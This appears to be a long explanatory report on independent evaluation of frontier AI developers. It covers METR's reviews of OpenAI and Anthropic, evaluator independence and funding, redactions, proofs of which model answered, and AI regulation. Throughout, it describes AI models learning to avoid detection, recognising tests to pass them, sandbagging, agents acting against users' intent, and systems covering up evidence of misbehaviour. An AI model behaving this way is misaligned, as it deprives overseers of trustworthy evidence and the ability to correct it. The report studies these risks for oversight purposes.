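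METR found these faults partly reassuring because they were fairly obvious and OpenAI had detected and reported them. This suggested that OpenAI would also detect something worse, such as systematic power-seeking. But METR wrote that it could become *more* concerned if future models showed far fewer faults, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

On this view, a developer gets some credit for finding bad behaviour and less than it might expect for finding none, because a clean record can have more than one explanation. If a developer penalises a model each time someone catches it lying, the model may learn to stop lying or to lie more carefully, and either would reduce the number of lies the developer finds. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* therefore includes guidance on whether training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment. METR says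 an ordinary evaluation before release cannot settle this, because the evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

Evaluation awareness can weaken a clean result. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous tendency. A harmless model always passes a certain test. A dangerous one fails half the time if it doesn't recognise the test, but always passes if it does.

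If dangerous models never recognise the test, a pass reduces the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 5%. If they recognise it four times out of five, they pass 90% of the time, and a pass reduces the chance only to about 9%, so the evaluator learns almost nothing from it. A failure would still prove that the model was dangerous, since in this example a harmless model never fails.

Running the test again would not help much if the model recognised it every time. The evaluator might learn more by making the test harder to recognise, or by studying what the model does in real work.

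### What OpenAI's written answers added

For its GPT-5 evaluation, METR asked OpenAI to answer an *assurance checklist*, a set of questions about things that could make the test results misleading. METR said the answers increased its confidence in its measurements of the model's abilities and monitoring of the model's reasoning.

A developer's written answers can help an evaluator interpret evidence because the developer knows how it made the model. For example, a harmless-looking chain of thought is much weaker evidence if the developer has trained the model to keep suspicious reasoning out of it. An evaluator cannot reliably detect such training by reading the chain of thought. If the developer says it did not do this, and the evaluator has good reason to believe it, the chain of thought becomes more useful as evidence.

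An evaluator's questions can also help an honest developer find its own mistakes. METR said its questions about Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, later in 2025, helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunication about whether its training methods might make the chain of thought harder to monitor. Staff can give a wrong answer in good faith when no one person knows everything about how the company trained a model.

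An outsider who cannot inspect the training records cannot tell a false answer from a true one. METR acknowledged that its methods in the Anthropic review would not have held up against a developer trying to game the process. OpenAI's checklist has the same weakness.

The public also had less information than METR. Lucas Sato of METR said that the public GPT-5 report left out details and specific language about the checklist, as well as some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, but that the redactions did not affect METR's conclusions. Still, the exact wording of an attestation can matter. "We did not reward the model for hiding its reasoning" is a stronger statement than "we are not aware of having rewarded the model for hiding its reasoning", which might only mean that nobody had checked.

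An evaluator may rely on a developer's answers again when it assesses the next model. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR started from its earlier finding that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to pose certain risks. It then judged that the new model was an incremental improvement, with no risk-critical changes to its architecture or training incentives. METR could measure the model's time horizon, 2 hours 42 minutes, by running it, but that could not show how OpenAI had trained it. If OpenAI's account of the training had been wrong, the earlier finding might not have applied to the new model.

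### Which model, which data, which computers?

Some important facts about a company, such as whether it uses the model that was tested, have little to do with how that model performs. Even an honest developer may have changed the model since the test, and an evaluator connected through an API cannot see what produced the answers. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Jois, Kayman and Ozdemir, 2026) points out that users of cloud services also have no guarantee that the intended model answered. An evaluator could compare the answers it gets with those the public gets, but Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) warns that judging a model's identity from its output alone is unreliable.

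An evaluator also cannot tell by testing the model whether the data are complete. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. The report only summarised the results, and an accurate summary can still omit unfavourable ones. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave out the underlying evidence.

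A developer that promises to put safety first may still use nearly all its computing power to make its models more capable, so how it divides that power matters. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research driven by AI took about 12%. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic said it planned to have embedded outside evaluators monitor such measures.

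As part of its August to October assessment, METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. The 6% figure therefore remains Anthropic's own estimate for a single week in July, though the withdrawal is not evidence that it is wrong. A large training run that started the following week could have changed the split considerably.

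The figure also depends on what counts as safety work. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and more useful to customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) would count anything that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. A company with a looser definition could truthfully report a larger share for safety without changing what it does.

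Dean and Larsen propose a way for outsiders to check such figures. Each company would log every job on its chips, including details such as who ran it, how long it took, and which code and data it used. The company would sort the jobs into categories, publish the totals (perhaps every two weeks), and have an outside auditor verify them. It would also describe a random sample of the projects it had classified as non-capabilities work, perhaps 30 at a time, with projects that used more computing power more likely to be selected.

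The sampling limit applies here too. If an auditor examined 30 such projects and found them all correctly classified, up to about 9.5% of the computing power in that category could still be misclassified. The sample would also miss any work on computers outside the log. Dean and Larsen list outside computing power and misclassification among the ways of cheating that worry them most, and warn that staff might mislead even the company's own leaders.

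One paper argues that its basic method for checking how AI companies use their computing power would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown in AI development, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of all computing power, the method could confirm a large change, such as a cut in capabilities research from about two-thirds of the total to 20%, but would be far too imprecise to show whether safety work gets 6% or 3%.

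### Proving which model answered

Cryptography may eventually let evaluators confirm which model they are testing without trusting the developer. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype for *provable inference* (inference means running a trained model to get an answer). The developer first publishes a *fingerprint* of the model's weights, a short code that commits the developer to those weights without revealing them. It supplies a proof with each answer, and anyone can check the proof against the fingerprint to confirm that those weights produced the answer. The proof is a *zkSNARK*, a type of zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its secret inputs.

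Earlier methods were too slow for large models. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) described the best existing zero-knowledge methods as thousands of times slower than running the model normally. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only previous proof for Llama 4 Maverick, an open Meta model with 400 billion parameters, took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve proves the same model's output at about 110 tokens a second on a single H100, a widely used AI chip, so 1,000 tokens would take about nine seconds. Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor.

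This is a big improvement, but producing the proofs still takes 70 to 95 times as much chip time as running the model. If an evaluation needed $10,000 of computing, proving every answer would add $700,000 to $950,000. The proofs are also large, at about 19 megabytes for a 1,024-token request. At that rate, the proofs for an agent that produced two million tokens would total about 37 gigabytes, and one processor would take about nine hours to check them.

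An evaluator could avoid most of this computing by requiring proofs for only a random sample of answers. Proving 1% of the answers would take roughly as much computing as the evaluation itself. If 300 randomly chosen answers all had valid proofs, the evaluator could be 95% confident that the developer had substituted another model for no more than about 1% of all the answers. The developer would have to commit to all the answers before learning which ones it had to prove. Otherwise, it could use the right model only for those.

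Constantin lists evaluators among the possible users, since they could confirm that they were testing the model the developer serves to customers. This would require the answers customers get to come with proofs for the same fingerprint. Checking the models a company uses internally would require proofs for its internal answers too. Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress", and the published test used an open model rather than one of Anthropic's.

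Even a perfect proof of a model's identity would leave the other problems unsolved. The model could still sandbag, and the company could have a stronger model for which it has published no fingerprint.

*Confidential computing* is another way to find out what a company's machines are doing. As *AViD Workshop 2026* explains, modern processors and some AI chips can provide evidence that nobody has tampered with the code running on them. This could help an auditor check, for example, that a company's logging software was the approved version. The auditor would still need to know about all of the company's chips and trust the manufacturer that built the feature into them.

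## How independent are evaluators of the companies they assess?

Readers have to decide how far to trust an evaluator when it publishes a conclusion without most of the supporting evidence. A developer could influence an evaluator by paying it, hiring its staff, editing its reports or denying it future access. METR takes no money from developers, but it depends on them for access and lets them remove material from its publications.

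AEF-1, a standard for third-party evaluations, covers independence, access and transparency. METR wrote in a 2025 progress report that its staff had contributed to the standard, so when METR judges itself against AEF-1, it is partly using its own rules. Independence, access and transparency often conflict. Anyone can test a public model independently and publish everything, but they will learn little about what happens inside the company. METR learned far more for its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, but much of it was information that Anthropic did not want published.

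### Who pays?

METR relies on donations. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. In late 2025, it had told donors that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026, or about $15 million in total. The commitments are nearly five times that amount, though they may cover several years.

METR's donors include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), foundations such as Pew and Packard, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK AI Security Institute. METR lists its donors without amounts, so the list does not show how heavily METR depends on its largest donor. Epoch AI's *Funders* gives the amount of every donation of $70,000 or more. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, gave Epoch $22.7 million in October 2026, after at least $11.9 million in earlier gifts since March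 2025, so Epoch depends heavily on one donor.

METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. Without the restriction on employee donations, people who had grown rich from a developer's shares could become METR's main funders.

The published rule doesn't mention investors, so it doesn't rule out indirect connections. The blog post *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) describes one. METR received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Coefficient's main funders are investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. If the $71 million includes the $10 million, about a seventh of the total came from the RAND programme.

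Gyges suspects that Coefficient gave RAND the money on the understanding that METR would get it, but acknowledges having no proof. Even if this is true, the grant would affect METR's findings only if METR expected to lose money by criticising Anthropic, and METR has criticised Anthropic repeatedly. Epoch AI, which Coefficient funds directly, has a closer connection to Anthropic's investors than METR does.

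Donors could also push an evaluator in the other direction, towards overstating risk. METR says it wants to help the world avoid catastrophic mistakes, and its donors presumably think such mistakes are likely enough to be worth preventing. An evaluator that never found anything worrying might struggle to raise money. METR's reviews are evidence against a strong bias of this kind, because in every one METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low.

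METR accepts free tokens, meaning free use of developers' models. Gyges objects that tokens are the main product these companies sell, and that METR's would be worth many millions of dollars if it sold them. How much this compromises METR depends on how it uses them. To test an unreleased model, an evaluator has to run it, and only the developer can supply it. Free tokens for testing are like an accountant's free access to the books. But METR also uses free tokens for its own research and engineering. It would otherwise have to buy those tokens, so they are closer to a gift. According to Bot Mutiny, METR used Anthropic's tokens mostly for data analysis in the November assessment.

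METR could probably afford to pay for some of this. The $400,000 worth of model use OpenAI provided for the Hugging Face investigation is about 0.6% of $71 million. But paying would not have been enough, because the investigators also needed OpenAI to raise the limit on how fast they could use the model.

Some of METR's money comes from governments. Besides the British donation, it earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. This funding gives METR no obvious reason to be lenient with developers, but developers might be more cautious about what they share with METR because it also works for an authority that supervises them.

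Other assessors do take payment from the companies they assess. Anthropic pays Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, about 14 times what METR raised in six months. This lets Accenture assign far more people to the work, but it could also lose a valuable client. Accenture would have much more reason to hold back criticism if Anthropic could cancel after a damaging report than if Anthropic had committed to the fees in advance.

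Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair compensation and that the field should model itself on larger, established industries. Financial auditing is the obvious model, and in that industry companies usually choose and pay their own auditors. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), a page from MINT Research, presents financial auditing as a warning and describes two alternatives, a pool of money from the whole industry and a rule that "auditees can pay but not select".

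Developers could all pay into a fund, and a separate board could choose who assesses each company. A developer that disliked a strict assessor could not then hire a more lenient one, and the assessor would not lose its fee by being strict. Developers might try to influence the board instead, so its members would need to be independent too. As long as access is voluntary, a developer could also refuse to admit an assessor it had not chosen.

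### Friends, former employers and future jobs

METR's stated policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and to disclose any that remain in the assessment they affect. Readers then know about a conflict, but they still have to guess how much it changed the findings.

Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR added that it worked from a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosted some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that under the independence rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic. For example, an accountant who had once lived with someone at the company would generally count as conflicted. The accountant's managers would also need to be free of such ties, because they control the accountant's career.

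METR would fail that standard by its own description of its staff. But applying the standard to frontier AI would exclude many of the few people who know how to assess it, because they have worked at developers or know people who do. For example, METR says its economist Tom Cunningham was previously a data scientist at OpenAI. Former employees know what records a company is likely to keep and can tell when an answer is incomplete. An evaluator that excluded them might be more independent but easier to mislead.

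Second opinions are also less independent than they appear because the field is small. Ryan Greenblatt took part in the Hugging Face investigation as Redwood Research's chief scientist, and METR now lists him among its technical staff. Evaluators who share colleagues and ideas about AI may make the same mistakes, even if none of them has obligations to a developer.

The prospect of a job at a developer can influence an assessor as much as a past job there. Developers and evaluators recruit from the same small group of experts, and developers can usually pay more than a nonprofit. An assessor who hopes to work at Anthropic has a reason to be lenient with it, and METR's rules on donations don't address this. An evaluator could require its staff to report any job approach from a developer, and take them off that developer's assessment if they want to pursue it.

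METR's earlier work creates a less obvious conflict. METR developed an early version of the idea that developers should strengthen their safeguards as tests show their models becoming more capable. Many developers have since adopted policies based on this idea, and METR has continued to help companies write them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is one such policy, and METR now reviews the risk reports that Anthropic writes under it. Accountants call this a self-review threat. People who helped design a system may be slow to notice that it doesn't work. METR could judge fairly whether Anthropic had crossed a capability threshold, yet be too ready to assume that thresholds are a good way to manage the danger.

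Gyges also thinks METR, with about 35 employees, is too small to check Anthropic, which has thousands. Size affects independence even when an evaluator is unbiased. The team that carried out the November assessment was equivalent to two and a half full-time people. A team that small cannot search a whole company itself, so it has to rely on the company's staff to point it to the right evidence.

### Who can change the report?

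Developers had different powers over the text of METR's publications in 2026, even when the same developer was involved.

| Publication | What the developer could do | What METR told readers |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May | Withhold non-public evidence, but not edit the text | Apart from the cuts it noted, nothing important to its conclusions was missing |
| Hugging Face investigation, August | Remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms | Apart from the cuts it noted, nothing important to its conclusions was missing |
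| Summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Review and edit the text | Anthropic could edit the text, and METR approved the final version |
| Assessment of research at Anthropic, November | Remove any non-public information | Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Review of Anthropic's claims about automated research, November | Remove any non-public information | METR had described every important cut |

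The summary for Claude Mythos 5.1 is the least independent of these texts. METR (2026) wrote the draft, Anthropic could edit it, and the agreed version appeared in Anthropic's system card. Readers cannot tell which sentences changed. Most of the evidence also came from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR had access to the model for ten business days and ran a few tests of its own. It called the assessment preliminary and explained the editing at the top of the page.

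For the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI had no right to rewrite the report, but it could remove almost anything that was not already public. Wijk and colleagues tried to agree with OpenAI on how to describe each cut. The report opened with a statement of whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an agreed description. This gave OpenAI a reason to accept a fair description, because otherwise the report would have opened with a warning that something important was missing.

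The statement covers only what the investigators were allowed to study. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its response to the attack, so evidence about them could be missing even if OpenAI redacted nothing. A developer that wants to avoid criticism on a subject may find it easier to leave it out of the agreement than to remove it from the report.

OpenAI also commented on the draft, and Wijk and colleagues made corrections and changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. Many of these changes probably improved the report, since OpenAI's staff knew the systems better. But a statement about redactions does not cover changes of emphasis. A report that opens with the agents' behaviour could leave a different impression from one that opens with the gaps in the evidence, even if both contain the same facts.

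Anthropic used its redaction rights heavily in METR's November assessment. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the best evidence for them, describing the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR used its right to disclose the redactions, and readers can see from its table of withheld evidence which parts of the argument they cannot check.

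Anthropic's reason is plausible. A detailed account of how the company had roughly doubled its pace would help its competitors, and if they sped up too, everyone would have less time to make AI safe. But the same cuts would also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, so outsiders can't tell which motive mattered more.

Even cuts made for a good reason can unintentionally mislead readers. Suppose METR had ten pieces of evidence, six suggesting that AI had greatly sped up the research and four suggesting that it had not. The six would probably reveal more about methods that work, which competitors would like to copy. If Anthropic removed five of the six and one of the four, readers would see one piece of evidence for a large speed-up and three against it.

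It is unclear whether Anthropic would want its progress to look rapid. The company was preparing to sell shares, and rapid progress may attract investors. But if AI doubled the pace of progress, Anthropic would reach the threshold in its own safety policy.

METR acknowledged that so much had been removed that readers have to rely on its judgement. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain how to interpret the evidence as a whole, so another team might have reached a different figure from the same evidence, even if neither team was biased.

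METR published its review of Anthropic's claims about automated research on the same day and under the same redaction rights, and was able to describe every important cut. How much the public learns therefore depends on how sensitive the subject is and how much the developer chooses to remove, as well as on the contract. A right to redact "any non-public information" leaves that choice almost entirely to the developer, since nearly everything an evaluator learns inside a company is non-public. A short list of categories that can be redacted would give the evaluator some grounds for objecting to a cut.

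### The price of being invited back

A developer that cannot change a report can still choose not to invite the evaluator back. The Hugging Face investigators admitted that this possibility influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR had promised to keep a company's early withdrawal secret, partly to protect its relationships with developers. Even an evaluator with the right to call a redaction unjustified risks losing future assessments by doing so.

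This pressure can work through many small, reasonable decisions. Suppose a harsh sentence has a 5% chance of ending an arrangement that would otherwise produce ten more reports. Publishing the sentence would then mean losing half a report on average, and the evaluator might sensibly soften it. If the evaluator does the same with 30 sentences, the report could end up much more favourable to the developer than the evidence justifies.

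Gyges considers this one reason METR cannot do the job of bank supervisors, to whom Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced its contract with METR, but Anthropic still describes the arrangement as voluntary.

When an evaluator depends on the company it assesses, its reassuring findings lose more value than its critical ones. Suppose a reader thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and an independent evaluator calls safe models safe 90% of the time and dangerous models safe 10% of the time. If this evaluator calls the model safe, the reader can be 90% confident that it is. If fear of losing access leads the evaluator to call dangerous models safe 40% of the time, the reader can be only about 69% confident in the same verdict. If the evaluator still calls safe models dangerous 10% of the time, the reader's confidence in a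 critical verdict falls only from 90% to about 86%.

METR's criticism of Anthropic did not help its relationship with the company, so that criticism deserves more weight than METR's agreement that the risk was low. METR said in May that Anthropic's evidence about automated research was inadequate, and in November that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own threshold.

Developers have not visibly punished METR for such findings. Anthropic gave six METR employees wide internal access five months after the May review. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November, after METR staff helped investigate the Hugging Face attack and found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. Developers have some reason to tolerate criticism, since approval from an evaluator that approved of everything would be worth little to them. But METR has not yet severely tested this tolerance. None of its reviews of Anthropic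 disputed the company's conclusion that the risk was low, and a finding that a model was too dangerous to release could harm a developer far more than a complaint about its evidence.

The case for accepting these conditions is that the public would otherwise know much less. Nobody outside Anthropic could have compared its private and public risk reports if METR had not been given access to the private one, and outsiders could not have read the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack without OpenAI's cooperation. Commentators who had only METR's published chart of Anthropic's progress could debate its shape but had little evidence of what caused it.

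This makes voluntary access worth having, even if an evaluator softens some of its wording to keep it. Access is most valuable when the evaluator can publish the evidence or reports something the developer would rather not hear, and least valuable when the evaluator reports a low risk based on evidence nobody else can see. An evaluator that works with several developers is in a stronger position than one with a single client, because it can keep operating if it loses one. A legal right of access would strengthen its position further, since a developer could not withdraw that right in response to a harsh report.

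## Must developers submit to outside evaluation?

Few laws give outsiders a right to examine a frontier developer. The EU can order an evaluation of a model sold there, while California and New York mainly require developers to disclose how far outsiders took part in the developers' own assessments. The companies have promised the White House that they will use outside auditors or evaluators, but nothing enforces that promise.

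### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model poses such risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate these models with up-to-date methods, including attempts to make them misbehave. Developers can do all of this with their own staff.

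Article 92 goes further by letting the European Commission evaluate a model itself if the company's documents aren't enough to judge compliance, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work and can demand access through an API or to the source code, but a company doesn't have to admit the experts unless the Commission asks. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine a company that refuses, by up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

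The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models contains a more regular duty. A developer can sign the code to show that it complies with the Act, and a signatory agrees to have qualified, independent outsiders test its systemic-risk models in addition to its own tests. There are two exceptions:

- the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process;
- the company looked early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint one.

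The exception for similar models should rarely cover a company's most capable new model, because it applies only if the new model does not score noticeably higher than the old one on relevant tests. The exception for companies that cannot find an evaluator after searching could matter more while evaluators are scarce. A company that uses it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, but it can still release the model.

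Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to send the EU's AI Office any available reports from outside evaluators, or to explain why they have none. The public may see only a summary. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show by other means that it meets the AI Act's duties, which don't include outside testing.

The Act mainly covers models that companies put on the EU market. It may not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research, like the unreleased one in the Hugging Face attack.

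California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, is a disclosure law. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a safety framework that covers how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A company could comply by reporting that no third-party evaluators were involved. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

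SB 53 can still make a voluntary promise binding. California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework, so a developer that promises outside testing in its framework has to carry it out. The developer can, however, change the framework, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The threat of a fine gives companies some reason to promise little and to keep their promises vague, since vague promises are harder to break.

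The law covers models that stay inside the company. Large developers must regularly send California's emergency services office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The developers do these assessments themselves, and no outsider has to check them.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows California's approach closely. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. METR's guide to safety regulations, written for staff at AI companies, also covers an Illinois law, SB 315.

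The newsletter *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* pointed out in May 2026 that no federal framework required companies to submit to independent assessment of risks from internal use. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced a bill, the AI Risk Evaluation Act, that would change this by requiring developers of advanced models to take part in a testing programme run by the Department of Energy. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) lists the bill among the texts that deal with loss of control.

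| Rule | Must outsiders evaluate the model or company? | Must the developer disclose outside involvement? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Only if the Commission orders it | To the authorities, in technical documents |
| EU code of practice | Yes for signatories, with two exceptions | To the AI Office, with at most a summary for the public |
| California, SB 53 | No | Yes, publicly |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No | Yes, publicly |
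| White House accord | Pledged, without enforcement | No such duty reported |

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. They agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

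1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and in use;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The pledge is broader than the one seven companies gave the Biden White House in July 2023. O'Brien and Miller reported that those companies promised security testing "carried out in part by independent experts". An outsider could do that testing with access to a model alone, but an auditor has to see inside a company to judge whether its controls work.

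But neither Mascellino nor Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports how much time or access the auditor would get, and those details matter a great deal. An auditor with two days and a slide presentation might satisfy the third layer, and so might one with six months and an employee's access. The auditor reports to the company's own board, and neither account mentions a duty to publish anything.

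The accord creates no new legal requirements and sets no penalty, though it mentions that laws might eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu reports that Dario Amodei described the accord as only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Anthropic and OpenAI have since brought in outside evaluators, but both had promised to do so before the accord, so it probably had little effect on their decisions.

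### What METR wants developers to do

METR made two proposals in 2026, both addressed to developers.

| | After an incident | During normal development |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The company logs incidents, and independent researchers lead the investigation or review it in depth | Developers work with METR |
| What triggers it | A serious case of agents acting against human intent | No particular incident |
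| What the public gets | Findings about what the agents did and why | Evidence on alignment, control and AI R&D acceleration |

It published the proposal on incidents on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. An investigation should establish what drove the agents and how training had produced that motive, because the remedy depends on the cause. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that the same bad action could come from a harmless mistake or from a model deliberately subverting its controls. A developer could stop the mistake with a simple filter that blocks certain text, but a model that was subverting its controls would find a way round the filter.

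METR wants outside researchers to be able to look for the cause by running the models involved and trying to reproduce the behaviour. The Decoder reported that they would also need complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and permission to use AI to search the training data for similar incidents. The most thorough investigation would include *ablation tests*, in which researchers remove part of the training data and check whether a new model trained on the rest still misbehaves.

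An investigation this deep has to be rare. METR's Frontier Risk Report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. If three people spent four weeks on each, the work would take about 11 person-years. METR therefore reserves full investigations for the worst cases and suggests narrower inquiries first to establish basic facts quickly.

The choice of trigger matters as much as the access. SB 53 requires companies to report "critical safety incidents", but most of its definition covers cases where someone is killed or injured, or where a catastrophic risk becomes real. The rest covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face attack injured no one, so it would count only if it met that last description, which is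 arguable, whereas METR's trigger would clearly include it.

The other proposal, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, is meant to give the public regular evidence before anything goes wrong. METR wants to know whether a company's incidents point to worse misalignment that training may have hidden, whether its agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up improvements in its models' abilities. The proposal describes how developers could produce and share this evidence with METR's help. METR would gain influence and access if companies adopted the proposal.

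METR has been more cautious about legal requirements. In its March 2025 advice on the US government's AI plans, it recommended that the government prepare to require outside oversight of safety plans above some threshold of scale, if circumstances warranted it. Its president, Chris Painter, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that policymakers need reliable information about what people have observed from AI systems (Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

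### What aviation and accounting add to the case for compulsion

Under a voluntary system, the most careless developer can stay out, and outsiders then learn least about the company they most need to examine. A company that agrees to evaluation can also change its mind. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Hawley, who chaired the hearing at which Painter testified, said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined an invitation to it. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that the Hugging Face attack dominated the discussion.

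The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, can investigate a plane crash in the United States without the manufacturer's consent, and it can compel witnesses to testify and companies to hand over documents. The airline must preserve the wreckage and flight recorders until investigators take over. The manufacturer's engineers usually help, because they know the aircraft best, but the NTSB decides what to investigate and writes the conclusions.

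A similar power could have greatly helped the Hugging Face investigation. Investigators could have asked why staff let the test continue in June, and traced the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. A duty to preserve evidence might have helped just as much, since OpenAI had shut down the research model. Such a duty would mean keeping a model's weights and transcripts where agents cannot alter them. In October 2026, METR argued that companies should treat the tools they use to observe agents as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems had started to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

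The two experts whom Common Dreams quoted on the need for a federal investigator wanted it to bring in outside specialists and use its legal powers to get them the evidence. They did not want it to replace METR. They argued that no existing agency had both the mandate and the expertise. Toh (2026), in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, also called for a government inquiry into systemic failures, as a step towards regulation.

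Aviation law also protects cooperation with investigators in a way that AI law does not. A person suing for damages cannot use the NTSB's conclusions as evidence, though they can use the facts its investigators collect. After the Hugging Face attack, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. Hawley suggested a general rule for AI developers, "if you break it, you pay for it". Such a rule would give companies a strong reason to prevent harm, but also a reason to show investigators as little as possible. A compulsory system could reduce that conflict by keeping investigators' conclusions out of damages suits, as aviation law does.

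Crash investigations begin only after the harm, which is a serious limitation if the first AI accident could be a catastrophe. Financial audits, by contrast, happen every year whether or not anyone suspects a problem. US law requires companies with publicly traded shares to have an outside auditor and prohibits their executives from misleading that auditor. A similar law for AI developers would strengthen their written answers to evaluators, which are among the weakest kinds of evidence in AI evaluation. Evaluators still could not check every answer, but an executive who knowingly gave a false one would risk prosecution.

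Car safety is weaker evidence against compulsory evaluation than some people think. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* points to Euro NCAP, which has published independent crash-test ratings since 1997. Testing is voluntary, but manufacturers take part because good ratings are valuable to them. However, carmakers in Europe must also meet compulsory safety standards before they can sell a car, so the ratings reward them for doing better than the law requires. The ratings also work because buyers care about crashes that could hurt them, whereas a customer choosing an AI model gains little from knowing how well the developer controls its unreleased agents.

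### Objections to a legal duty

**Leaks.** Each organisation with access to a developer's secrets gives thieves another target. If ten evaluators each had an independent 2% chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18%. A leak could expose a training method, which would harm the developer commercially, or a working cyberattack, which would endanger the public. METR's two security incidents in 2026 show that attackers do target evaluators.

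A law could limit the danger by allowing only a few evaluators and requiring them to work on the developer's own machines. The EU code already requires evaluators to have adequate security to qualify. The government could also set the rules on what evaluators may publish, so that a developer would not decide alone what counts as a secret. These measures would not remove the risk, but the developer's own staff, who may number in the thousands, already pose a similar one. The objection is much stronger against publishing everything than against letting a small team see it.

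*The situation we are in* quotes someone at METR describing it and other independent organisations as "woefully under-resourced". They were struggling to build tests fast enough, answer developers' safety claims and carry out all the evaluations that companies and governments wanted.

METR's assessment of research at Anthropic took two and a half people 11 weeks, or most of a quarter. Repeating it every quarter at all six companies that signed the accord would take about 15 people. If METR's other two subjects, alignment and control, each needed as many, the total would be about 45, which is more than METR's staff of about 35. The evaluators would need rare skills, and many would come from the developers themselves.

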